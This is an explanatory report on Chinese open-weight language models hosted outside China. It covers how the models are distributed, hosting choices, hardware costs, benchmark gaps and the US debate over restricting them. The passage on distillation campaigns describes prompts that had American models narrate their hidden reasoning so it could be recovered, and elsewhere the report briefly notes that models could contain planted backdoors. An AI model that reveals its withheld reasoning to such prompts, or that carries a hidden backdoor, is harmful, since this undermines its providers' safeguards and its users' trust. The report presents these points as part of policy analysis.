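# Chinese open-weight AI models hosted outside China: distribution, jurisdiction and control

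## How Chinese models are released and run outside China

Several Chinese companies publish large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, as files that anyone can download. The main ones are DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou; Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, which makes Qwen; Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that makes Kimi; and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which makes GLM. A bank in Frankfurt or a university in Nairobi can run these models on its own machines without contacting the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, keep the files for the models behind ChatGPT and Claude to themselves and sell access over the internet.

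Governments usually regulate foreign technology through the supplier that ships the goods or operates the service. With an open-weight model, the supplier may have no further role once it publishes the weights, depending on how people obtain the model and who runs it.

### Weights, open weights and open source

A language model is a large mathematical function, and its weights (also called parameters) are the numbers in it. Developers train the model by feeding it huge amounts of text and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its predictions of the next word. To produce an answer, a computer converts the user's text to numbers, uses the weights to calculate one token (a word or piece of a word), then repeats the calculation for the next. Anyone who has the weights, a description of how the network's layers fit together, and powerful enough hardware has the complete working model.

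An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. People often call such models "open source", but Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, uses that term more strictly, for releases that also include the training data and code, such as the OLMo models that Lambert helped build at the American institute Ai2. Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are only open-weight by this standard, as are Meta's Llama models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in summer 2026, Nvidia's catalogue page lists the size of the training data and the methods of collection and labelling as "undisclosed". An outsider can run, test and alter such a model, but cannot check what it learned from or rebuild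 it from scratch.

### The steps of a release

Developers normally launch a model commercially before publishing its weights. Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, followed a similar pattern. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model was on Moonshot's paid service on 23 October, with full weights promised by 4 November, and *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) confirms that they arrived on Hugging Face. In the twelve days between, the model was available only through Moonshot.

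A developer publishes a model by uploading its files to a repository, a page on a model hub, which is a website that stores and distributes model files. The contents vary little from one company to the next. *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* (Liu) lists the files for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2: a licence, a configuration file with the dimensions of the network, a template for laying out conversations, deployment guides, and the weights, split into 62 numbered files. The repository also has a README, which serves as the model card, a public description of the model with its test results and instructions for use. K3 is bigger, with 96 weight files according to Hyperstack (2026), a cloud company that had it running the day after release.

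The weight files use the safetensors format, which holds numbers and no executable code. Other files in the repository can contain code. The loading instructions on Moonshot AI's K3 page include a setting named "trust_remote_code", which lets Python scripts from the repository run on the user's machine.

Developers generally put their code and technical reports on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. With K3, Moonshot also gave away tools for running the model more efficiently and stably, as Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reported, and developers anywhere, the United States included, could use, copy, modify and pass on the result. (K3's licence attaches conditions to some large commercial uses; many other Chinese licences have almost none.)

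Other people then run, copy and modify the model. vLLM is free software for running language models on servers, and its programmers had instructions for K3 ready before the weights were published. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026) still describes its memory figure as an estimate "until the checkpoint is published". Some users copy a repository to another address, which makes a mirror; the K2 file list above comes from one such copy. Others compress the weights to fit cheaper hardware, or train the model further, for example on legal texts or a language it handles badly, and upload the result under a new name as a derivative model. Companies also publish add-ons. Nvidia has released a small one for Kimi K2.6, under an Nvidia licence, that speeds up the large model by drafting several tokens ahead for it to check. vLLM's recipe for K3 offers a similar drafting model from a firm called Inferact. A popular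 release soon has many copies and derivatives, and the developer has no technical means of recalling any of them.

### Who owns the hubs

Hugging Face, the most important hub, is an American company headquartered in New York. More than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). In that post, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the dominant AI chipmaker Nvidia, announced that his company had agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. He promised that the site would keep supporting open models "from every model builder" and would not require Nvidia hardware.

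Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. In October the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). On 4 December Nvidia was still aiming to close the deal in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

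GitHub, based in San Francisco, belongs to Microsoft, and ModelScope, the main Chinese hub, belongs to Alibaba. Chinese developers commonly publish on both ModelScope and Hugging Face, an American hub, partly because the Chinese authorities block Hugging Face. The model card for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, links to both.

ChinaTalk's *Hugging Face Blocked!* (2023) dates China's block of Hugging Face to 12 September 2023 at the latest, after a short outage in May. Hugging Face confirmed the block on 20 October. A spokesperson told Matsakis (2023), in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms 'regrettable accessibility issues' in China*, that there was "not much we can do against government regulations for now". There is less evidence about the current situation. An undated thread on the company's forum, *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, describes the main site as still blocked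 and the part that hosts demonstration apps as newly unreachable. GitHub has not been blocked in this way, which is why the Hugging Face block surprised a former GitHub employee writing in Interconnect's *China May Stay Permanently Behind the US in Generative AI*. Chinese developers therefore use Hugging Face largely to show their models to foreigners, while ModelScope serves the public at home.

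### Three ways to use the same model

People can use a model like K3 through the developer's own service, through another company that hosts it, or by running it themselves. The weights can be identical in all three cases, but where the user's data goes and who can cut off their access differ.

The simplest route is the developer's own service. A user opens the Kimi app, or a program sends text to Moonshot's API, an internet address that returns the model's reply. Willison tried K3.1 Pro this way on its first day, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Every prompt goes to servers that Moonshot controls. Moonshot can store the prompts, change the model behind the API, raise the price, or close the account. Governments can also interfere, and the bans several have issued on Chinese AI apps apply to this route.

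An inference provider is a company that runs a model on servers it owns or rents and sells access to it. Fireworks and Together AI, both in California, built their businesses largely on open-weight models. The provider downloads the weights once. Customers' prompts then go to the provider, and nothing technically needs to reach the developer. The provider can withdraw the model, and so can any cloud company it rents servers from. A developer such as Moonshot cannot turn the model off, and its only remaining control is legal, through the licence. Customers need to check which company is running the model, because some intermediaries resell access to many hosts, including the Chinese developers' own servers.

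Self-hosting means running the downloaded model on hardware that the user owns or rents. Under vLLM's instructions for K3, the user starts a server with one command and then sends requests to "localhost", the computer's name for itself. The access key field contains the word "EMPTY" because there is no outside company to pay. Prompts stay in the building when the user owns the machine. A cloud company that rents out the machine has physical control of it and can end the contract. The model files do not expire, so an organisation can use its copy for as long as the hardware lasts, but it has to find and install any later fixes itself.

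| Way of use | Who runs the servers | Who can see the prompts | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or API | The Chinese developer, on its own or rented machines | The developer | The developer; governments, by blocking the app or address |
| Inference provider outside China | The provider | The provider, and possibly its cloud landlord | The provider or its landlord; a government with power over either |
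| Self-hosting | The user | The user; on rented machines, possibly the cloud company | The user; on rented machines, also the cloud company |

Switching between these arrangements is easy. Moonshot's API and a vLLM server accept requests in the same format, which OpenAI made standard, so a programmer moving from Moonshot's servers to a provider in Virginia often needs to change little more than an address, a key and the model's name. A "powered by Kimi K3" label on a product therefore doesn't show where its users' data goes.

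### Why size decides who runs what

In principle all three routes are open to everybody. In practice the size of the model closes some of them. The space that a model takes up follows from a simple formula:

storage in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often train models with 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. At that precision, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model takes up 16 GB. Quantisation compresses the model to 4 GB by rounding each parameter to 4 bits, usually with a modest loss of quality. An ordinary laptop can hold a model of that size in memory while running a browser.

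K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 TB at 4 bits each, 350 times as much. That size can't easily be reduced further, because Moonshot trained the model for 4-bit weights and published it in that form. Hyperstack measured the actual files at 1,560.94 GB, somewhat more than this calculation gives. The 4-bit format adds a small scaling number for each block of 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 TB. Parts of the network that Moonshot kept at higher precision probably account for the rest.

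All this has to fit in the fast memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic, with room left for the conversation in progress. Before release, vLLM's developers estimated a minimum of 1,680 GB and recommended at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Hyperstack used older hardware, 32 H100 chips with 80 GB each, spread over four machines. This cost $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month.

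K3's design reduces the computation needed to run it, but not the memory. It is a "mixture of experts": most of its weights sit in separate blocks, called experts, and for each token a small routing component picks 16 of the 896 experts in each layer. Only about 104 billion parameters, under 4 per cent of the total, are used to compute any one token. As a rule of thumb, a model needs two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so K3 needs roughly 200 billion operations per token, while a conventional model of its size would need 5.6 trillion. The router chooses again for every token in every layer, and its choices can't be known in advance, so all 896 experts have to be readily available. Some can be left on a disk and loaded when needed, but this makes the model much slower.

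A cluster of this kind costs the same whether it serves one person or several hundred, which favours companies that can share it among many customers. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, so the $64 hourly rent for Hyperstack's set-up would buy 6.4 million tokens. An organisation renting that set-up would have to generate about that much text every hour, day and night, before it saved any money (this ignores input charges, and K3.1 Pro is slightly newer than the model Hyperstack ran). Few organisations need that much. Those that self-host the largest models mostly have another reason to do so, such as confidential data, and have a data centre to house them; Dell's catalogue lists K3 for one of its servers with Nvidia B300 chips. So small Qwen models spread to laptops and office computers, where nobody can count them, while people who use K3 mostly get it from Moonshot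 or an inference provider.

### From Qwen's first uploads to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Many Chinese laboratories built their first models on LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Alibaba published its own Qwen-7B in August 2023, and DeepSeek released a coding model that November. DeepSeek V2 followed in May 2024, and V3, released that December, came close to the best closed models then on sale. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts V3 at 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 95.5 on a composite of four tests, with the best result of the period set at 100. Llama 2, the leading open-weight model of 2023, scored 39.9 on the equivalent scale, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

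DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 was the turning point in public attention to Chinese open-weight models. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it appeared four months after OpenAI showed the first model of that kind. Within days Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history. Microsoft added R1 to its Azure catalogue and to GitHub Models, a service for trying out models, on 29 January, and Amazon offered it the next day. Through these services, American companies could use R1 without sending data to China.

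DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. It made them by distillation, which here meant training existing models on R1's outputs. Four were based on Qwen models and two on Meta's Llama. The smaller ones can run on a laptop. A model's nationality can quickly become hard to state. The two Llama-based models, for example, started with American weights, were retrained in Hangzhou on a Chinese model's outputs, and can be downloaded from a site based in New York.

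Other Chinese developers followed DeepSeek's example and released weights, including Baidu, which had kept its models closed. Lambert's timeline dates the Qwen3 family to April 2025, MiniMax-M1 to June, and Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 to July. OpenAI responded in August with its own open-weight release, gpt-oss.

Releases sped up again in 2026. GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 came out in February, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, GLM-5.2 in June, K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. K3 was the largest open-weight model at the time, and it did well in independent comparisons. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and passed the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's general ranking of text models. The newest large Chinese release is K3.1 Pro. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, now the strongest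 American open-weight model.

### How far behind the closed models

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds the day a closed model on public sale first reached that score. The best open-weight model, the Chinese K3.1 Pro, scores 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scores 323 and was 177 days behind the closed models, about three months further back than K3.1 Pro.

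This kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. At release, R1 was 130 days behind, K3 was 95, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was 71. The lag varies from release to release, so these figures don't show that the gap is steadily closing.

Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that combines many tests into one index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Scores at launch can make the gap look even smaller. Willison noted that on 23 October a different Artificial Analysis index ranked K3.1 Pro ahead of every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5.

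The general figure may understate how far open models lag, for two reasons. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests that apparently dates from around the release of DeepSeek V4, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. K3 has since narrowed the gap. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, estimated that it shrank from a disputed six to nine months to about three to five, but that estimate rested mainly on public rankings. The lag also varies by subject. In computer security, where governments worry most, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months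 behind in October 2026.

All of these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy. American laboratories hold back stronger models for months of testing. The gap to those models is longer, but outsiders cannot calculate by how much.

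## The case for restricting Chinese models

Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, have made the most developed official case for restricting Chinese open-weight models. In a joint report that their committees published on 20 November 2026, they argue that American companies are building products on models whose makers answer to the Chinese government, that customers often cannot tell, and that removing the models will cost more the longer the US government waits.

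### The House inquiry

The chairmen opened their inquiry on 29 April with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb. They made the letters public in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had reportedly built its Composer 2 model on an open-weight model from Moonshot. Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and had publicly called it "fast and cheap". In late July the chairmen sent a similar letter to DoorDash, the food delivery company.

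Over seven months the committees gathered documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from the three companies. They also received classified briefings, consulted leading AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics. Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the chairmen chose Airbnb and Anysphere because their use of Chinese models had already been publicly reported. The AI developers the committees consulted presumably include some that compete with the Chinese firms. Part of the evidence is in a classified annex, which outsiders cannot check.

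The report has five findings:

1. Companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and much of this use is hard to track.
2. They choose the models for cost, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes at the price and quality they want.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply the data that trains Chinese ones.
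4. Beijing uses open release as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, backs it with policy and capital, and has reached the stage of making money from it.
5. The risks grow as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The chairmen accept that customers have sensible reasons for using these models. In their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they mention lower costs and less reliance on a few proprietary suppliers. They ask for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", which would be much less restrictive than a ban.

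### What the chairmen would restrict

Only some of the report's twelve recommendations are restrictions. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, the Homeland Security Committee also urges their removal from federal systems. The Department of Homeland Security had already ordered civilian agencies in October to remove DeepSeek technology from their systems, and Moolenaar responded to that order in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The infrastructure bar reaches further than the other restrictions because it would bind private companies that may have no government contract.

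Other recommendations would not restrict the models. The chairmen want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where a model came from, and systematic testing of Chinese models. They also want Washington to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to direct agencies to use those developers' products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A further proposal is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. The bars would be hard to enforce without such a list, because a federal contractor that buys a coding assistant may have no other way of finding out that it runs on Kimi.

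None of these measures would stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer its customers. They resemble a proposal from the previous year by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China. FDD (2025) called on Congress to ban Chinese models, including open ones, from critical infrastructure and government devices, extend the ban to contractors, and support American open models.

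### The argument behind the recommendations

The chairmen's case rests on four premises: the developers answer to Beijing, state-backed low prices create dependence, their models spread under other names, and acting late is expensive.

The chairmen write that a company adopting a model also takes in the priorities and choices of the people who trained it. They cite federal tests in which leading Chinese models repeated Communist Party narratives far more often than American ones did. These results are a reason to worry about what a developer puts into a model before release. They are weaker evidence of control afterwards, since Beijing can order Moonshot to change its next model but cannot alter the copy in an American data centre. They also do not support the chairmen's stronger claim, in the April letter to Airbnb, that companies are "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese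 state".

China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen say Chinese developers lose a lot of money and keep operating with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. New licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, argues more broadly that wide adoption gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

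If the subsidies end, customers of Moonshot's API are exposed to a price rise, but a company with its own copy of K3 is not. Any leverage over that company has to come from the next model, which Moonshot might sell only as a service or not release abroad. The company would then have to decide how much it mattered that its own model was ageing.

The premise about renaming is the best supported, since derivative models often have new names. Composer 2 is reportedly one example. The chairmen add that each product can carry the original model's training and behaviour "without disclosing its origin".

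### How far the Huawei comparison holds

The chairmen cite telecoms to show that delay is costly. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from two Chinese manufacturers, Huawei and ZTE, threatened American networks. Carriers, especially small rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen give DJI as a similar example. Its cheap drones became common among police forces, farmers and utilities before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

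The commercial pattern does carry over from telecom equipment to AI. Small firms with tight budgets choose the cheap product that works, each purchase looks harmless, and nobody tracks the total. Mark Montgomery of the FDD told Smalley that companies and utilities would "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to lower their initial costs. Finding the product later may even be harder with AI, because a radio on a mobile phone mast has a location and a serial number, while a modified Qwen model may be several suppliers removed from the company that uses it.

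Network equipment carries other people's traffic and needs spare parts and software updates over many years, often from the manufacturer, which may also have remote access for maintenance. A weights file needs no such support, and its developer loses control of it on publication, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out. However, the developer could still have trained unwanted behaviour into the file before release.

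AI models are also easier to replace than Huawei equipment, which required crews to visit masts and install new hardware. A company that uses an unmodified model through an inference provider can often switch by changing a few settings and doing some testing. Switching takes longer if the company has trained the model on its own data or built software around the model's particular behaviour, and the chairmen say it can take months. That engineering is a real expense, but a much smaller undertaking than physically removing equipment nationwide. AI users also change models often because better ones appear every few months, whereas carriers expect masts to last for years.

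The comparison with Huawei is a good argument for keeping records of which models a company uses, because a company that knows this can replace them fairly cheaply if it ever needs to. It is a weaker argument for removing the models immediately, because a model file on the user's own server mostly lacks the features that made Huawei equipment dangerous and expensive to replace.

### The distillation charge

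In their third finding, the chairmen accuse the Chinese developers of taking their models' abilities from American models. Distillation, which DeepSeek used to make its smaller R1 models, is common in the industry, but American companies forbid customers to distill their models into competing ones. Anthropic also limits Claude's commercial availability in China.

OpenAI started an inquiry with Microsoft soon after R1 appeared in January 2025, and in February 2026 told the House China committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to TechInformed. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic counted 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The White House also alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns in an April memo, which Axios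 covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The most detailed government account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published on 8 September 2026. It names six companies.

| Company | Period | American models named | What the agencies say the company took |
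|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agent skills, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude (including Fable 5), GPT, Gemini, Grok | Software engineering and mathematics, for Kimi models including K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service dialogue and image creation, for Qwen |
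| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Written reasoning and software engineering, for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 family | Coding and agent skills, for Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Billions of tokens of output |

According to the agencies, the companies sent requests to the American APIs directly, through cloud providers, and through resellers that strip out customer information. They also used "transfer stations", grey-market relays that hide where a request comes from, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. When an American company blocked one route, software moved the requests to another. Some prompts asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to recover reasoning that the provider keeps hidden (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*,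 2026).

Much of this is plausible, but the agencies published little that outsiders can check. Their entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills but include no account records, sample exchanges or comparisons of outputs. The DeepSeek entry names GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after R1 and V3 first came out. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, which may explain some of the list, but the stated period still ends before GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 came out. The Moonshot entry includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to run.

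The agencies' largest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which they say involved billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of the total. A small amount of such data can still improve a model substantially in the last stages of training, when it learns to reason and follow instructions. Distillation may therefore have helped a great deal, but the figures do not show that the companies needed it.

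Anthropic can observe the traffic most directly because the requests reached its own servers, but it is also a competitor that wants tighter export controls. In September it published new figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Dellinger (2026) reports them in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* as more than 23 million user inputs from Moonshot between May and July and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Anthropic says the two companies passed their own users' conversations to Claude, including names, email addresses and company data, and trained on the replies. People running Kimi on their own servers would not have been affected. In late October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reported new allegations about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

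### Replies from the companies and from Beijing

The Next Web reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the September advisory. In July, a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, had replied personally after Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes Xian's joke that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Fifteen days may be long enough for a last round of training on Fable's answers, though it is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch. Xian's reply also does not address the older Claude models on the agencies' list.

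China's Commerce Ministry said the K3 accusations had no evidence or legal basis, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It also called them a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named none. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026).

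China's internet regulator may take at least part of the matter more seriously. Dellinger, citing The Information, writes that the Cyberspace Administration of China questioned executives over the possible leak of users' data to Claude, and then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot. An investigation does not prove the accusations, but it is hard to reconcile with the official line that they are groundless. The American agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not allege that the government had ordered them.

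The double-standard complaint has some merit. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training (Fortune, 2026). Several AI experts quoted by Shen pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so "theft" is a doubtful word. The agencies themselves describe violations of the American companies' terms of use. But using fake accounts and disguising traffic is still deceptive, regardless of what Anthropic did with books.

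### From the developer's conduct to the user's

If the allegations are true in every detail, American companies would have good reason to close accounts and sue, and the government might impose sanctions on the developers. Showing that a hospital in Ohio should stop running the resulting model would require a further argument, because the hospital deceived nobody.

The chairmen could answer that using a copied model rewards the copying. That is fair for customers who pay Moonshot, but most people who run K3 themselves pay it nothing, although their interest may help it attract investors and paying customers. In the letter to Anysphere, the chairmen also argued that copied models lack the originals' safeguards and may help hostile states, terrorists and criminals. They now point to Z.ai's cyber capabilities and to attacks on South Korean banks with a tool that reportedly used a DeepSeek model.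 That danger comes from people who would ignore American procurement rules, and the model files would still be online even if every federal contractor deleted its copy.

The September advisory instead recommends action against the copying itself. The agencies advise American AI companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a company will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who then gets worse answers without knowing it. Still, these measures target the developers accused of misconduct, as do the House report's recommendations under the heading "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction".

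### Proposals for a wider ban

Some American politicians want broader restrictions than the chairmen do. In January 2025, days after R1 came out, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China. It would also ban exports of American AI technology to China and joint research with Chinese institutions. Congress has not passed it.

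In 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Department considered putting DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would require American exporters to get a licence to supply them. Officials also discussed an advisory against using Chinese models, and drafted an executive order to make American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models that they host. Tom's Hardware reported after K3's launch that officials had paused these plans after colleagues objected to the effect on markets, then revived them in 2026 after new Chinese releases.

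By November the administration was considering a milder measure. Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, reported that officials might require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, in order to discourage use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. A disclosure rule could apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose use of Qwen the proposed bars would not affect, but they could keep using the models if they disclosed it. The chairmen published their report hours after President Trump returned from talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where Trump had spoken warmly of China.

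## The case for leaving the models available

Reports of a complete ban on Chinese models spread within days of Moonshot's presentation of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and opponents organised almost as fast. On 19 July David Sacks, who had been the White House's chief AI adviser and was by then an outside adviser, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). On 21 July Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). The next day, 179 start-ups wrote to the administration through a new group, the Little Tech Association. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an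 open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, Fireworks and Together AI sell access to them, and DoorDash signed at about the time the House chairmen were asking about its use of Chinese models. The letter defends open weights in general and never mentions China, which made it easier to sign. OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell closed models, both signed, but Anthropic did not. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had indirectly made clear on 23 July that he did not support a ban.

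### Data that stays on the user's machine

Self-hosting keeps prompts away from the Chinese developer, which removes the main worry about Chinese AI apps. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that people can use open Chinese models "with relatively little risk" (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). The British law firm Mishcon de Reya says open models remain important for professional uses such as sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing.

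A local Chinese model even has an advantage over a closed American one on this point. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's filters. Some hospitals and law firms cannot let any outside company keep their data like this, wherever it is based.

The privacy argument covers only where the data goes, not what the developer trained into the model before release. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, warns against a blanket ban but accepts that Chinese models could come with backdoors, flaws that someone plants to exploit later. Still, the privacy argument is a good reason to treat the weights differently from the Chinese companies' apps.

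### A check on the closed laboratories

In June 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million output tokens from V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for the same number from Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). The fourteenfold difference overstates DeepSeek's price advantage, because V4 performed about as well as a Claude model from February and Fable 5 was much newer. But plenty of work does not need the strongest model, and *Meet the American techies who don't care where 'good enough' AI models come from* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) describes developers who had reached that conclusion.

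Open weights also hold prices down in a way that another closed competitor would not, because any company with enough GPUs can host the same model. A provider that charges far more than the model costs to run will lose customers to one that charges less. Other firms can build their own products from the model. The legal start-up Harvey trained K3 on legal data to make a model called Tenet, which Sacks cited in August as an example of American innovation, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won't Stop China* (2026).

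The start-ups said that a ban would "function as a tax on intelligence". Suhail Doshi, founder of Particle, went further and predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" (The Next Web, *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*). That is probably an exaggeration, since many start-ups could switch models and survive with bigger bills. The ones in real danger are those whose products are profitable only at the prices of Chinese models, and those that have heavily retrained a Chinese model.

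Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July that barring American businesses from these models "would protect US AI companies from competition", but added that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open models. An unnamed person close to the administration told Axios that the leading laboratories or their allies raised the idea of such a ban with it every three to five months. It is hard to know how much of Sacks's charge is true, because the Axios account comes from one anonymous source and Amodei has an interest in the matter.

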